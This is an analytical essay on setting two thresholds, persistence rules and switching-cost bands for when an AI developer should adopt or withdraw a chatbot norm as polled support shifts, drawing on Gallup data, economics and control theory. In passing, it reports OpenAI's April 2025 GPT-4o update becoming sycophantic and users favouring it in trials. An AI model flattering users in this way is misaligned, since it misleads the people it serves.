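Suppose a panel of 20 people has been evenly split on a norm, and at the next reading 12 of them favour it. Each member answers against their own settled view one time in ten. If settled opinion is still ten against ten, the chance of exactly 12 votes in favour is 9 per cent. If two members have really come to favour the norm, it is 30 per cent. A reading of 12 is therefore about three times as likely after a real change as without one. But if real changes of this size occur at only one reading in 20, the chance that this reading reflects one is still only about 15 per cent.

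No threshold can separate real change from noise here, because both produce the same number, 60 per cent. Raising the threshold screens out more of both.

A second reading of 12 would raise the chance of real change to about 36 per cent, and a third to 65 per cent, as long as people's slips are independent from one reading to the next. This is the argument for a persistence requirement. However, repeated readings take time, and until they are complete, a fast real change looks just like noise.

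With 1,000 people, independent slips could not plausibly explain a ten-point jump. The uncertainty is then about whether the shift will last, which sociologists have studied by interviewing the same people three times. If people who change their answers keep the new ones, their third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If they stray from a fixed view and return to it, the third should resemble the first and second equally. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* puts this into a formula for the expected third answer:

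$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\phi\beta y_2+(1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

A value of $\phi$ near 1 indicates lasting change, and a value near 0.5 indicates temporary departures from a settled view. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, refined the method and applied it to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, most of them put to three separate groups of people. Of the 536 resulting sets of answers, 71 per cent fitted settled views better, 16 per cent fitted lasting change better, and the rest were unclear. Lasting change seemed rare and mostly tied to major public events. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that a changed answer is not permanent.

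Their finding supports keeping the incumbent norm when the signal first moves. But the three interviews took about four years, which is too long to wait for most decisions about a chatbot. If a developer shortened the gaps to a few weeks, the effect of a news story might not wear off by the third interview. Opinion in a country can also shift because younger people replace older ones, and a developer who only re-interviewed the same people would miss that.

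Asking people for their reasons can indicate earlier whether a change of view will last. Someone who can name the argument that changed their mind is more likely to keep the new view than someone who doesn't realise they ever answered differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong aren't worried by reversals that people make for a reason, and they cite experiments in which a strong counter-argument changed some people's moral views. But people describe their own reasoning imperfectly. In the kidney study, the participants with the steadiest answers named more features as important than they appeared to use when choosing.

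An organised campaign can last for months and supply its members with arguments, so neither repeated answers nor the reasons people give will expose it. Comparing groups is a better check. If support rises among people who usually disagree with one another, a campaign by one side is unlikely to be the cause. A campaign is much more likely if support rises in an open consultation but stays the same in a random survey. However, a developer who insisted on agreement across groups would be slow to follow a real change that began in one of them, as many moral changes have.

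## How many reversals two thresholds prevent, and how long they delay real change

Suppose a developer uses the signal that campaigners find hardest to distort, a random survey that asks new people the same question each time. We can then calculate how often a given pair of thresholds would reverse a norm because of noise alone, and how long those thresholds would delay a real change.

The developer polls 1,000 people every week. If the true level of support is $\mu$, written as a fraction, the standard error of each poll (the typical distance between its result and the truth) is

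$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{1000}}$$

This is about 1.6 percentage points when support is near one half. The errors closely follow a normal curve, and in the basic model they are independent from week to week.

### When opinion stands still

If true support stays at exactly 50 per cent, every change to the norm is a mistake. With a single threshold of 50 per cent, each weekly poll is equally likely to fall on either side, whatever the last one showed. The norm therefore changes in half of all weeks on average, or 26 times a year.

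With two thresholds, only one of them matters at any moment: $L$ while the norm is in force and $U$ while it is not. If the thresholds are equally far from 50, the weekly chance of a switch is the same in both states:

$$p=1-\Phi\left(\frac{U-50}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is in percentage points, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve below $z$ standard errors. An adoption threshold of 53 is 1.90 standard errors above 50, so $p$ is 0.029 and the norm reverses 52 × 0.029 = 1.5 times a year. A threshold of 55 is 3.16 standard errors above 50, so $p$ is about 0.0008 and the norm reverses once every 24 or 25 years.

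The table gives the same calculation for other widths. Its last two columns show the average number of weeks the rule takes to adopt a norm once true support has settled at 52 or 54 per cent.

| Thresholds | False reversals at 50% | Weeks to adopt at 52% | Weeks to adopt at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 only | 26 a year | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 49 and 51 | 14 a year | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 48 and 52 | 5 a year | 2.0 | 1.1 |
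| 47 and 53 | 1.5 a year | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 46 and 54 | one in 3.4 years | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| 45 and 55 | one in 24 or 25 years | 35 | 3.8 |

The first few points of width between the thresholds account for most of the prevented reversals. Moving from a single threshold to 47 and 53 prevents more than 24 reversals a year, and widening the gap to 45 and 55 prevents only another one and a half. Whether preventing those last reversals is worth the extra delay depends on how much harm a reversal does.

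These figures are sensitive to the size of the polling error. Gallup (2026), the American polling company, gives a margin of error of 4 points for a sample of 1,001 adults, which includes the error added by weighting the answers to match the population. That corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points, rather than the 1.6 given by the textbook formula. With a standard error of 2 points, thresholds of 45 and 55 produce a false reversal about every three years, and thresholds of 47 and 53 produce three or four a year. A developer who chose 45 and 55 using the textbook formula would get about eight times as many false reversals as expected. To get back to one in 24 years, the thresholds would have to be a little over 6 points from the middle instead of 5.

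A single threshold also causes frequent reversals when opinion leans slightly to one side. If support is steady at 52 per cent, one poll in ten still falls below 50, and the norm changes nearly ten times a year. With thresholds of 47 and 53, the norm, once adopted, would change about once every 12 years.

### When opinion has really moved

The delays in the table come from the same formula, with 50 replaced by the new level of support. If support settles at 54 per cent, a weekly poll has a 26 per cent chance of exceeding 55, so the norm takes effect after about 4 weeks on average (1/0.26). At 52 per cent, the chance is 2.9 per cent and the average wait is 35 weeks. Half of the waits at 52 per cent last no more than 24 weeks, but one in ten lasts longer than 18 months.

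Actual support stays below 55 per cent in both cases. The rule adopts the norm only because a poll eventually overstates support, by at least one point in the first case and three points in the second.

As a result, more precise measurements can lengthen the delay. If the developer averages each month's four polls and applies the thresholds to the average, the standard error halves. A settled majority of 54 per cent then takes about 39 weeks to trigger a change instead of 4, and one of 52 per cent would take more than a thousand years. Larger samples also lengthen the delay. With 10,000 people polled each week, a 54 per cent majority takes about 45 weeks.

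Averaging normally makes a detector better. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) simulates a sensor whose average reading rises from 0 to 3 when a fault occurs, with the alarm limit set at 1.7. Averaging eight readings at a time cut false alarms from 39 to none and missed alarms from 263 to 31, with a delay of six seconds. Averaging helped because the faulty level was above the limit. A majority of 52 per cent is below the adoption threshold, so measuring it more accurately makes a developer less likely to adopt the norm.

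So a band from 45 to 55 does two separate jobs. It screens out polling error, and it requires a majority of 55 per cent before anything changes. Noise partly hides the second job, because a lucky poll can let a smaller majority through. (Whether blocking a small majority is fair is a question about entrenchment, which comes later.)

### Two readings in a row

Widening the gap between the thresholds is one of several ways to prevent false reversals. *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* (Naghoosi, 2011) lists three common techniques for industrial alarms: deadbands, filters that smooth the readings, and delay timers, which are persistence requirements.

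Suppose the developer uses the narrower thresholds, 47 and 53, but changes the norm only after two consecutive polls past the relevant one. Let $p$ again be the chance that one poll is past it, and let $E$ be the average number of weeks until two in a row are. After one such poll, the next either completes the pair, with probability $p$, or sends the count back to zero. The average wait from that point is therefore $1+(1-p)E$ weeks, and

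$$E=1+p\,[1+(1-p)E]+(1-p)E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E=\frac{1+p}{p^2}$$

When true support is 50 per cent, $p$ is 0.029 and $E$ is about 1,230 weeks, or 24 years, almost exactly the same as with the 45 and 55 thresholds. But when true support is 52 per cent, $p$ rises to 0.26 and the norm takes effect in 18 weeks instead of 35.

Requiring two polls above 53 works because it squares the probability of getting one. When nothing has changed, the chance of two is 0.029 × 0.029, or about 0.0008, which is also the chance of one poll above 55. When support has moved to 52, the chance of two polls above 53 is 7 per cent, because each has to overstate support by just over one point. The chance of one poll above 55 is only 3 per cent, because it has to overstate support by more than three points. Noise alone is therefore equally likely to satisfy either rule, but a small real change is more likely to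 satisfy the two-poll rule.

The next table compares four rules that rarely make false reversals.

| Rule | False reversals at 50% | Weeks at 52% | Weeks at 54% | Weeks at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poll past 45 or 55 | one in 24 or 25 years | 35 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Two in a row past 47 or 53 | one in 24 years | 18 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Two of the last three past 47 or 53 | one in 12 years | 12 | 2.8 | 2 |
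| Nine in a row on the other side of 50 | one in 20 years | 16 | 9 | 9 |

The wide band is fastest when opinion jumps a long way, because one poll is enough. The last rule, which has no band, takes at least nine weeks however large the change, but it requires only a bare majority and works faster with better polls. With 10,000 people polled each week, it would adopt a norm supported by 52 per cent in about nine weeks, whereas the wide band would in practice never adopt it.

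Engineers have worked out the same trade-off for alarms. Adnan's thesis derives the average delay for deadbands and delay timers by treating the alarm as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and checks the results by simulation. In one example, requiring four readings instead of one cut the rate of false alarms from 25 to under 3 per cent and raised the average delay from 0.2 to 5 readings. The thesis also shows that the delay depends on how far the fault moves the readings past the limit, so a ten-second timer does not delay every alarm by about ten seconds, as is commonly believed. Similarly, a norm with 52 per cent support is delayed much longer than one with 60 per cent.

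### When one week's error carries over

Adnan's formulas, like the ones above, assume that successive readings are independent, but polls often aren't. The polling company may reach too few people from the same group every week, re-interview the same people, or start its fieldwork during a month-long news story.

Correlated errors weaken persistence rules most. Suppose true support is 50 and the standard error is still 1.6 points, but errors in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.5. After one poll above 53, the chance that the next is also above 53 rises from 3 per cent to about 20 per cent. The second poll is no longer an independent check, so the two-poll rule makes a false reversal about every four years instead of every 24. The rule that waits for nine polls on one side of 50 is weakened even more, because correlated errors tend to come in long runs. The band from 45 to 55 is hardly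 affected, because a single poll is no more likely than before to be five points out.

A larger error reverses the ranking. If the errors are independent but have Gallup's standard error of 2 points, the two-poll rule makes a false reversal about every four and a half years and the wide band about every three. A developer would therefore need to know whether the polls' errors are independent or tend to go in the same direction for weeks. Past surveys on a question where opinion was stable could help show which.

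Opinion may also fluctuate. Suppose news stories move true support around 50 with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently each week. The combined standard deviation is then 2.5 points, and thresholds of 45 and 55 produce about 1.3 reversals a year. Some of those reversals would follow real shifts in opinion that had disappeared by the next week. A longer persistence requirement would help, as long as it outlasts the news stories.

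### The least time between two switches

All of these figures are averages. Control theory offers something firmer when the signal cannot move quickly. If the support signal changes by at most $r$ points a week and the band is $w$ points wide, two switches are at least

$$\frac{w}{r}$$

weeks apart, the time the signal needs to cross the band.

In the proof in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, an AI agent chooses between two controllers for a machine. It switches to one when a score reaches $h$ and to the other when the score falls to $-h$, so the band is $2h$ wide. If the score never changes faster than $M$ per second, switches are at least $2h/M$ seconds apart. (Where the band varies with circumstances, $h$ is its smallest half-width.)

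The gap matters in that setting because frequent switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. In one simulation, the theoretical minimum average time between switches was 1.3 seconds, and the machine became unstable when the average fell to about that level. The necessary gap grows if the agent is also adjusting its controllers or acting on old information. An agent that always picks whichever controller looks best at the moment can therefore do worse than one that waits.

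For a norm, the hard part is finding $r$, because the bound depends on the fastest movement in opinion rather than the average. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, an average of 1.7 points a year, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). If opinion never moved faster than that, a ten-point band would keep switches almost six years apart. But in the same series, support rose 9 points between May 2010 and May 2011, and at that rate the minimum gap between switches would be about 13 months.

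Part of that jump was probably polling error, which the simple bound leaves out. Suppose every poll is within $e$ points of the truth. A poll above $U$ then shows only that true support is above $U-e$, and a later poll below $L$ shows only that it is below $L+e$. Opinion need have moved only $w-2e$ points in between, so the switches are at least

$$\frac{w-2e}{r}$$

weeks apart. With a ten-point band, polls accurate to 3 points and opinion that moves by at most half a point a week, the minimum is 8 weeks instead of 20. With thresholds of 47 and 53, nothing is left of it. Even the 8 weeks are not certain, since about one poll in 17 is more than 3 points out.

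A band alone therefore doesn't limit the rate of switching if the signal can jump. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares two ways of switching between controllers and notes that the one using hysteresis can allow a high rate of switches. The alternative is a dwell time, which works like the deadtime in the heater program. It always limits the rate, but the system's output can go almost anywhere during the wait. For a norm, this would mean keeping to a rule for months while support for it collapsed. A persistence requirement also gives a weak guarantee. If the developer must see two weekly polls past a threshold before switching, switches are at least two weeks apart however wildly the polls move.

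### Support for same-sex marriage

Two long-running Gallup questions show how the rules behave with real opinion, which doesn't stay at 50 per cent or settle neatly at 52. Support passed 50 per cent and kept rising on one issue, while the two sides stayed close for decades on the other. Neither question concerns AI, and the norm in each example is hypothetical and depends only on the level of support.

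Since 1996, Gallup has asked Americans whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages. Here are the readings around the crossing.

| Poll | May 2010 | May 2011 | Dec 2011 | May 2012 | Nov 2012 | May 2013 | July 2013 | May 2014 | May 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be valid (%) | 44 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 60 |

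All the earlier readings in the series are below 47, and all the later ones are 58 or higher. If the norm is not in force at the start, the rules give these results.

| Rule | Switches | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 50 | 3 | on May 2011, off December 2011, on November 2012 |
| Thresholds 47 and 53 | 1 | on July 2013 |
| Two in a row past 47 or 53 | 1 | on May 2014 |
| Thresholds 45 and 55 | 1 | on May 2015 |

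Under the single threshold, the norm was adopted, dropped seven months later and adopted again eleven months after that. The fall in the polls from 53 to 48 could easily have been noise, since each had a standard error of about 2 points. The other three rules avoided both reversals, but they delayed adoption by 8, 18 and 30 months beyond November 2012, when the norm was adopted for good under the single threshold.

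Several polls fell exactly on a threshold, and the rules as defined here require a reading beyond it. If a reading of 53 had been enough, the 47 and 53 rule would have triggered adoption of the norm in May 2011, more than two years sooner. The 45 and 55 rule would have triggered it a year sooner if 55 had counted. With whole-number percentages and only one or two polls a year, a developer has to say in advance what happens when a reading equals a threshold.

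Gallup reports that support fell from its peak of 71 per cent in 2023 to 65 per cent in 2026, mostly because of a decline among Republicans. None of the four rules would respond to this drop, because 65 per cent is still well above every threshold.

### "Pro-choice" and "pro-life"

In the second question, people say whether they consider themselves "pro-choice" or "pro-life" on abortion. Gallup's main series (2026) has 40 readings between September 1995 and May 2026. The "pro-choice" share began at 56 per cent, stayed between 41 and 51 from 1997 to 2021, and has been between 51 and 55 since 2022.

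Between 4 and 12 per cent of people chose neither label, so a developer could reasonably define the support signal as the "pro-choice" share of everybody asked or of only those who chose one of the two labels. The table starts with the norm in force because the first reading is above 55 on either definition. An exact tie again leaves the norm unchanged.

| Rule | Share of everybody | Share of those who chose a label |
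|---|---|---|
| Threshold 50 | 6 switches: off Aug 1997, on Nov 1997, off Jan 1998, on May 2006, off May 2007, on May 2022 | 8 switches: off May 2009, on May 2011, off June 2011, on Dec 2012, off May 2013, on May 2014, off May 2019, on May 2020 |
| Thresholds 47 and 53 | 2 switches: off Aug 2001, on May 2022 | 2 switches: off May 2009, on May 2015 |
| Two in a row past 47 or 53 | 1 switch: off July 2009 | none |
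| Thresholds 45 and 55 | 1 switch: off May 2009 | none |

Two thresholds reduced the number of switches from six to one or two under the first definition, and from eight to two or none under the second. Two thresholds work best on series like this one, where opinion keeps returning to the middle.

But under both the wide band and the two-poll rule, the definition of the signal decided whether the norm was in force for the last 17 years. On the first definition, which counts everybody, both rules withdrew the norm in 2009 and had not restored it by May 2026, when 53 per cent of people called themselves "pro-choice" and 42 per cent "pro-life". On the second, which counts only those who chose a label, neither rule ever withdrew it. Counting everybody treats people who refuse both labels as opponents of the norm, which makes it harder to reach 55 per cent and easier to fall below 45. The second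 result was close. In May 2012 the share was 45.05 per cent, and Gallup's rounding alone could have hidden a reading below 45.

Earlier questions in a survey also seem to affect the answers to this one. Gallup sometimes asked it alone and sometimes after asking whether abortion should be legal. On 3–5 August 2001, when it was asked alone, 52 per cent of people said they were "pro-choice". A week later, when it followed the question about legality, 46 per cent did. Chance could account for some of the gap, but a developer who applied a single threshold to both sets of surveys would have had a norm in force one week and withdrawn it the next.

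Since 2022 the "pro-choice" share has averaged 53 per cent over five annual polls. Gallup (2026) links the rise to the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* ruling on abortion, a draft of which leaked in 2022, and calls it the new normal. If the true share stays at 53 per cent and the standard error is 2 points, each poll has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 55. Under the wide band, weekly polls would restore the norm in about six weeks, and annual polls in about six years. The model's delays were in weeks only because its polls were weekly. A developer who can afford only one good survey a year would therefore do better with a narrower band, but would have to accept more false reversals per poll.

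## How the cost of switching sets the distance between the thresholds

Separating the thresholds helps screen out sampling error, but a developer with perfect polls would still have a reason to keep them apart, because changing a norm has a cost and opinion may move back. A developer who adopts a norm when support reaches 51 per cent, and withdraws it a month later when support slips to 49, incurs that cost twice and ends up with the original norm.

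### When a firm should enter a market and when it should leave

Avinash Dixit solved a version of this problem for firms in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). He considered a firm that can start or stop selling a product whose price follows a random walk, so past movements do not help predict the next one. The firm's best policy is to enter the market when the price rises above an upper trigger, leave when it falls below a lower one, and otherwise carry on as before.

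Suppose each unit costs $1 to make. Starting production costs $4 per unit of annual output, which the firm can't recover, and stopping is free. The interest rate is 2.5 per cent, and the price has no trend but typically moves by about 10 per cent over a year. If the price were certain to stay the same, the firm should enter at any price above $1.10, which covers the $1 production cost plus $0.10 of annual interest on the entry cost, and leave at any price below $1. With an uncertain price, the model gives an entry trigger of $1.47 and an exit trigger of $0.77.

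The firm stays out at $1.20 because the price may fall again, and a firm that has not entered loses nothing if that happens. Once in the market, it stays at $0.90 despite the losses, because if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the $4 again to return. Dixit treats the idle firm and the active firm as options on each other, since each can become the other at a cost.

Even a small entry cost keeps the triggers well apart. If the cost falls by a factor of 100, from $4 to $0.04, the triggers are about $1.07 and $0.94, and the gap between them is still almost a fifth as wide as before.

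Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms wait until the price is well above their long-run average cost before investing, and stay in business through long periods of losses.

The idea has been applied to rules as well as firms. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare adopting a law to investing in a productive asset, because a legal system cannot recover the cost of making a law that turns out to be ineffective or undesirable. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* treats committing to a policy the same way and finds that the resulting policy has hysteresis.

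### The same calculation for a norm

For an AI norm, support takes the place of the price. Let $x$ be the lead, the number of percentage points by which support exceeds 50 per cent. The lead follows a random walk with variance $s^2$ per week, and the developer always knows its exact value. Following the less supported norm costs $k$ per point of lead per week, and each switch costs $K$. Future costs count as much as current ones.

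Let $G(x)$ be the advantage of already having the norm in force over not having it, including any later gains and losses. By symmetry, $G(0)=0$. The advantage can never exceed $K$, because a developer without the norm can always adopt it at a loss of $K$.

Between the thresholds nobody switches, and $G$ changes for two reasons. Having the norm in force is worth $kx$ a week, which is negative when support is below 50. The random movement of $x$ also changes $G$ by $\tfrac12 s^2G''(x)$ a week on average, since small rises and falls cancel except where $G$ curves. Together these must come to zero:

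$$\tfrac12 s^2G''(x)+kx=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad G(x)=cx-\frac{k}{3s^2}x^3$$

Two conditions at the adoption threshold $b$ determine $c$ and $b$. The advantage must equal the cost of switching, so $G(b)=K$, and its slope must be zero, so $G'(b)=0$. If $G$ were still rising when it reached $K$, waiting a little longer would pay. If it were falling, it would already have passed $K$, and the developer should have switched sooner. The slope condition gives $c=kb^2/s^2$, and putting that into $G(b)=K$ gives

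$$\frac{2kb^3}{3s^2}=K\quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\left(\frac{3Ks^2}{2k}\right)^{1/3}$$

The withdrawal threshold is at $-b$, so $b$ is half the width of the band. If $s=1$, $k=1$ and $K=18$, then $b$ is 3 points and the thresholds are 47 and 53 per cent. A $K$ of 18 means the developer would accept 18 weeks with the norm one point on the wrong side to avoid one switch. Only the ratio of $K$ to $k$ matters, so the developer doesn't have to express either in money.

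De Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012) reached the same formula in *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* for a trader who switches between the largest allowed bet on a rising price and the largest allowed bet on a falling one. Their explanation also works for norms. Suppose support is just below the adoption threshold and the developer adopts the norm early. If support then passes the threshold, the developer would have switched anyway. If it instead falls to the withdrawal threshold, the developer has switched twice, and waiting would have avoided both switches. At the best threshold, the expected benefit of having the better supported norm in the meantime equals the chance of that fall times $2K$, the cost of the two switches.

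### Why small costs produce wide bands

Because $b$ is proportional to the cube root of $K$, making $K$ a thousand times smaller, 0.018 instead of 18, shrinks $b$ only tenfold, to 0.3 points. Near the edge of the band, the less supported norm costs about $kb$ a week, and support takes roughly $b^2/s^2$ weeks to move a distance $b$. Waiting therefore costs about $kb^3/s^2$, which is tiny when $b$ is small, so even a very small switching cost makes waiting worthwhile.

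A developer who ignored the chance of opinion moving back, and assumed that every lead would last six weeks and then vanish, would get a very different threshold. They would switch whenever $6kx$ exceeded $K$, which puts the threshold at 3 points with a $K$ of 18, but only 0.003 points with a $K$ of 0.018.

Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, stresses that hysteresis is important even when an action is only slightly costly to reverse. In one of the paper's two models, menu costs, which a firm pays to change its prices, cause about a hundred times as much hysteresis as they do under earlier economists' assumptions.

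Small switching costs matter so much because a random walk that reaches a line usually crosses it many times. *Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* (2026) shows this for a worker whose best job depends on a randomly changing level of pay. If changing jobs were free, the worker could have to change infinitely many times to always have the best one. A developer with a single threshold and perfect, continuous measurement would have the same problem.

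However, the result depends on how often the developer reads the signal. If support typically moves by a whole point between weekly readings, it rarely lands within 0.3 points of the middle, and there are no rapid crossings to avoid. De Lataillade and colleagues show that when each step is large compared with the switching cost, the best threshold is $K/k$. With a $K$ of 0.018, that is about 0.02 points, so the band almost disappears. The formula that gives 0.3 points would be roughly right for hourly readings of users' ratings, because support would then move by less than a tenth of a point between readings. With a $K$ of 18, the best thresholds for weekly readings are also somewhat closer together than 47 and 53, but the band remains.

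The example also assumes that opinion moves fast. An $s$ of 1 point a week is about 7 points over a typical year, but American support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of 1.7 points a year. If support typically moved by 2 points a year, a $K$ of 18 would justify a $b$ of only 1.3 points. With thresholds that close together, weekly polls of 1,000 people would cause about eleven false reversals a year. The wider band would then be needed because of polling noise.

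A larger sample reduces the band needed for polling noise but not the band that switching costs justify. *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (2018) connects the two bands in the case where someone estimates a fixed quantity and each revision has a cost. The best band then narrows as data accumulate, just as a confidence interval does. Opinion can change, so a developer who follows it still needs a band however much data they have.

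### What a switch costs

The most visible part of $K$ is the work of retraining and testing the model. Testing matters because a change to one norm can alter behaviour elsewhere, as OpenAI found when its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Users also bear part of the cost of switching, because they have to adjust their habits and products. In *The Virtues of Hesitation*, Khan and Stinchcombe (2014) count a similar cost for new laws, since citizens have to readjust to the new rules. They add that much of a constitution's value lies in its stability, which lets people coordinate and know what to expect from each other.

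Switching between norms also creates unfairness. If a chatbot refuses a request on Monday and grants an identical one from someone else on Friday, it has treated two people differently for no reason either could have known. A developer can make a change easier for users by phasing it in, but this makes the unfairness worse, because two people may then get opposite answers on the same day.

Cheaper retraining reduces only the developer's own costs. Suppose $K$ is 18, with 10 from retraining and testing, 6 from broken reliance and 2 from unequal treatment. If retraining and testing became free, $K$ would fall to 8 and $b$ would fall from 3 points to 2.3. Some changes already cost almost nothing to make, such as the line that xAI added to Grok's standing instructions and soon removed. A developer who looked only at engineering costs would conclude that a norm set this way needs almost no band.

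Frequent switching can hide how much it harms users. If a norm changes every few weeks, people stop building anything that depends on it, so each further change disrupts less. But they have also lost the benefit of a predictable chatbot, and measuring the disruption from each switch misses that loss.

Nobody can measure reliance or unfairness precisely, but precision matters less because the width of the band depends on the cube root of $K$. If a developer's estimate of $K$ is twice the true value, the band is only 26 per cent too wide. An eightfold overestimate would double the width.

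### When opinion does not move at random

In a random walk, the next movement is as likely to be up as down, whatever has happened before. But opinion may tend to return to the middle, as it did for decades on Gallup's "pro-choice" question. De Lataillade and colleagues solve this case too. If a lead loses a tenth of its size each week on average, and $s$, $k$ and $K$ are 1, 1 and 18, then $b$ is about 3.5 points instead of the 3 points for a random walk. A slightly wider band is best because any lead is likely to shrink by itself.

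A steady trend has the opposite effect on adoption. If support is rising, a lead is less likely to disappear, so the developer should adopt the norm sooner and be slower to withdraw it. Both thresholds therefore move down slightly. In the example, a rise of 1.7 points a year would lower them by about 0.2 points.

A random walk also leaves no role for a persistence requirement, because a 2-point lead that has lasted a year is no more likely to continue than one that has lasted a day. Khan and Stinchcombe study situations in which the age of a change does help predict how much longer it will last. They show that when a response can be overtaken by a further change, waiting is worthwhile only if further changes become less likely over time. Where they do, a developer should prefer to wait to see whether a shift lasts, even if support is already well past the threshold.

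The main examples are two amendments to the US constitution. Women's suffrage took 72 years from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and proved permanent, while Prohibition, adopted in 1919, lasted 14 years. The temperance movement was as old as the suffrage movement, so nobody could have predicted which change would last from the age of the campaigns alone. The state records were better evidence, because by 1915 a dozen states had granted women full suffrage, and people there had lived with the change and kept it.

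More volatile opinion does not always justify a wider band, although the cube-root formula implies that it does. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that, for a broad class of random processes, the band tends to widen as costs rise, but the effect of volatility depends on the process. *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty* (Bertola, 2009) gives the example of a mushroom that grows every day but may be picked by somebody else. The greater that risk, the smaller the mushroom worth picking. Similarly, a developer considering a new safety norm should wait less if a serious accident could happen in the meantime, because adopting the norm afterwards would not undo the harm.

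### Where the middle of the band should lie

So far the band has been centred on 50 per cent, which assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad. A chatbot with a norm against writing exploit code, like the one in Microsoft's draft, may help a criminal if it wrongly writes the code, and wastes a defender's time if it wrongly refuses.

Suppose that each week without the norm causes harm $p$ for every percentage point of people who want it, and each week with the norm causes harm $f$ for every point who don't. At a support level of $S$ per cent, permitting costs $pS$ a week and refusing costs $f(100-S)$. The costs are equal at

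$$S^*=\frac{100f}{p+f}$$

This is the middle of the band, and $k$ in the cube-root formula is $p+f$. If $p$ and $f$ are both 0.5, the middle is 50 and $k$ is 1, as before. If wrongly permitting is four times as bad, with $p$ at 2 and $f$ still at 0.5, the middle falls to 20 and $k$ rises to 2.5. With the same $K$ and $s$, the thresholds move from 47 and 53 to about 18 and 22. The band narrows because each point of support now makes a larger difference to the harm.

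A cautious developer could instead widen the band, for example by lowering the withdrawal threshold to 18 and leaving the adoption threshold at 53. This would make an existing refusal hard to remove, but a chatbot that started out permitting exploit code would go on doing so until 53 per cent of people wanted it to stop, which is the mistake the developer was most worried about.

Unequal switching costs do not move the midpoint between the thresholds in this model. Adoptions and withdrawals alternate, so if adopting the norm costs 30 and withdrawing it costs 6, the thresholds are the same as when each costs 18. A higher withdrawal cost therefore makes the developer slower to adopt the norm. Khan and Stinchcombe suggest something similar about women's suffrage, that taking away an existing liberty is so costly that doubts about whether opinion will last carry more weight.

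Switching costs can also work against caution. *Regulatory Actions Under Adjustment Costs and the Resolution of Scientific Uncertainty* models food regulators who can ban a practice early or wait for better evidence. Adjustment costs lead them to leave earlier decisions standing and bias them against an early ban. A developer who thinks permitting is the worse mistake therefore has to lower both thresholds or start with the norm in force, and cannot rely on the band for protection. (Switching costs are also a common defence of whatever norm happens to exist, a separate argument that depends on how the norm came about.)

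### If support is a poor measure of harm

The weakest assumption in the model is that a norm does more harm the less support it has. This is reasonable for matters of taste, such as how formal a chatbot should be, where most of the harm is people's dissatisfaction, but it may be badly wrong for other norms.

One problem is that the cube root depends on assuming that harm rises in proportion to the lead. Following the less popular norm may instead be equally harmful whether it trails by one point or ten, or harm may rise with the square of the lead, and the same derivation then gives different formulas. In the table, $k$ is the weekly harm at a lead of one point, set in each row so that $b$ is 3 points when $K$ is 18, and $s$ is 1 in every row.

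| Weekly harm of the less supported norm | Half-width $b$ | $b$ if $K$ = 18 | $b$ if $K$ = 0.018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at any lead ($k=2$) | $(Ks^2/k)^{1/2}$ | 3 points | 0.09 points |
| Proportional to the lead ($k=1$) | $(3Ks^2/2k)^{1/3}$ | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Proportional to its square ($k=4/9$) | $(2Ks^2/k)^{1/4}$ | 3 points | 0.5 points |

In every row, the band shrinks much more slowly than the switching cost, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact shape. But the band's width at a small switching cost varies with the shape by a factor of more than five.

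A more serious problem is that support may be a poor measure of harm. Suppose support depends partly on which norm is better and partly on fashion, so that each extra point of support indicates only an eighth as much harm avoided as the developer assumed. The correct $k$ is then an eighth as large, and $b$ doubles from 3 points to 6. The less a developer trusts support, the wider the band should be. If support indicated nothing about harm, the band would be infinitely wide, and the developer should decide on other grounds.

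Users can even favor the worse option, as they did in the trials of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Under the threshold model, keeping that version would have counted as harmless while most users approved of it. A norm can also badly hurt a small group whom the majority hardly notices, and no choice of $k$ fixes this, because $k$ multiplies the size of the lead, not the severity of the harm.

A developer who can measure harm more directly, for example by counting confirmed cases of fraud or self-harm linked to a chatbot, could use that count as the signal instead. The thresholds would then be numbers of cases instead of percentages of support. The switching cost would set the distance between them in the same way, because the calculation requires only a quantity that moves unpredictably and a level at which one norm becomes worse than the other.

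## Community Notes on X, a working system with two thresholds

The social network X uses two thresholds for fact-checks, which AI developers don't seem to do for their norms. Its fact-checking system, Community Notes, launched in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts they think are misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes to show everyone. It recalculates every hour, so a note can appear, disappear and come back.

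The notes cover disputed topics such as elections, vaccines and wars. X publishes the code and the data, so researchers can follow tens of thousands of collective judgements as the ratings arrive, whereas AI companies have left a record of only a handful of reversals.

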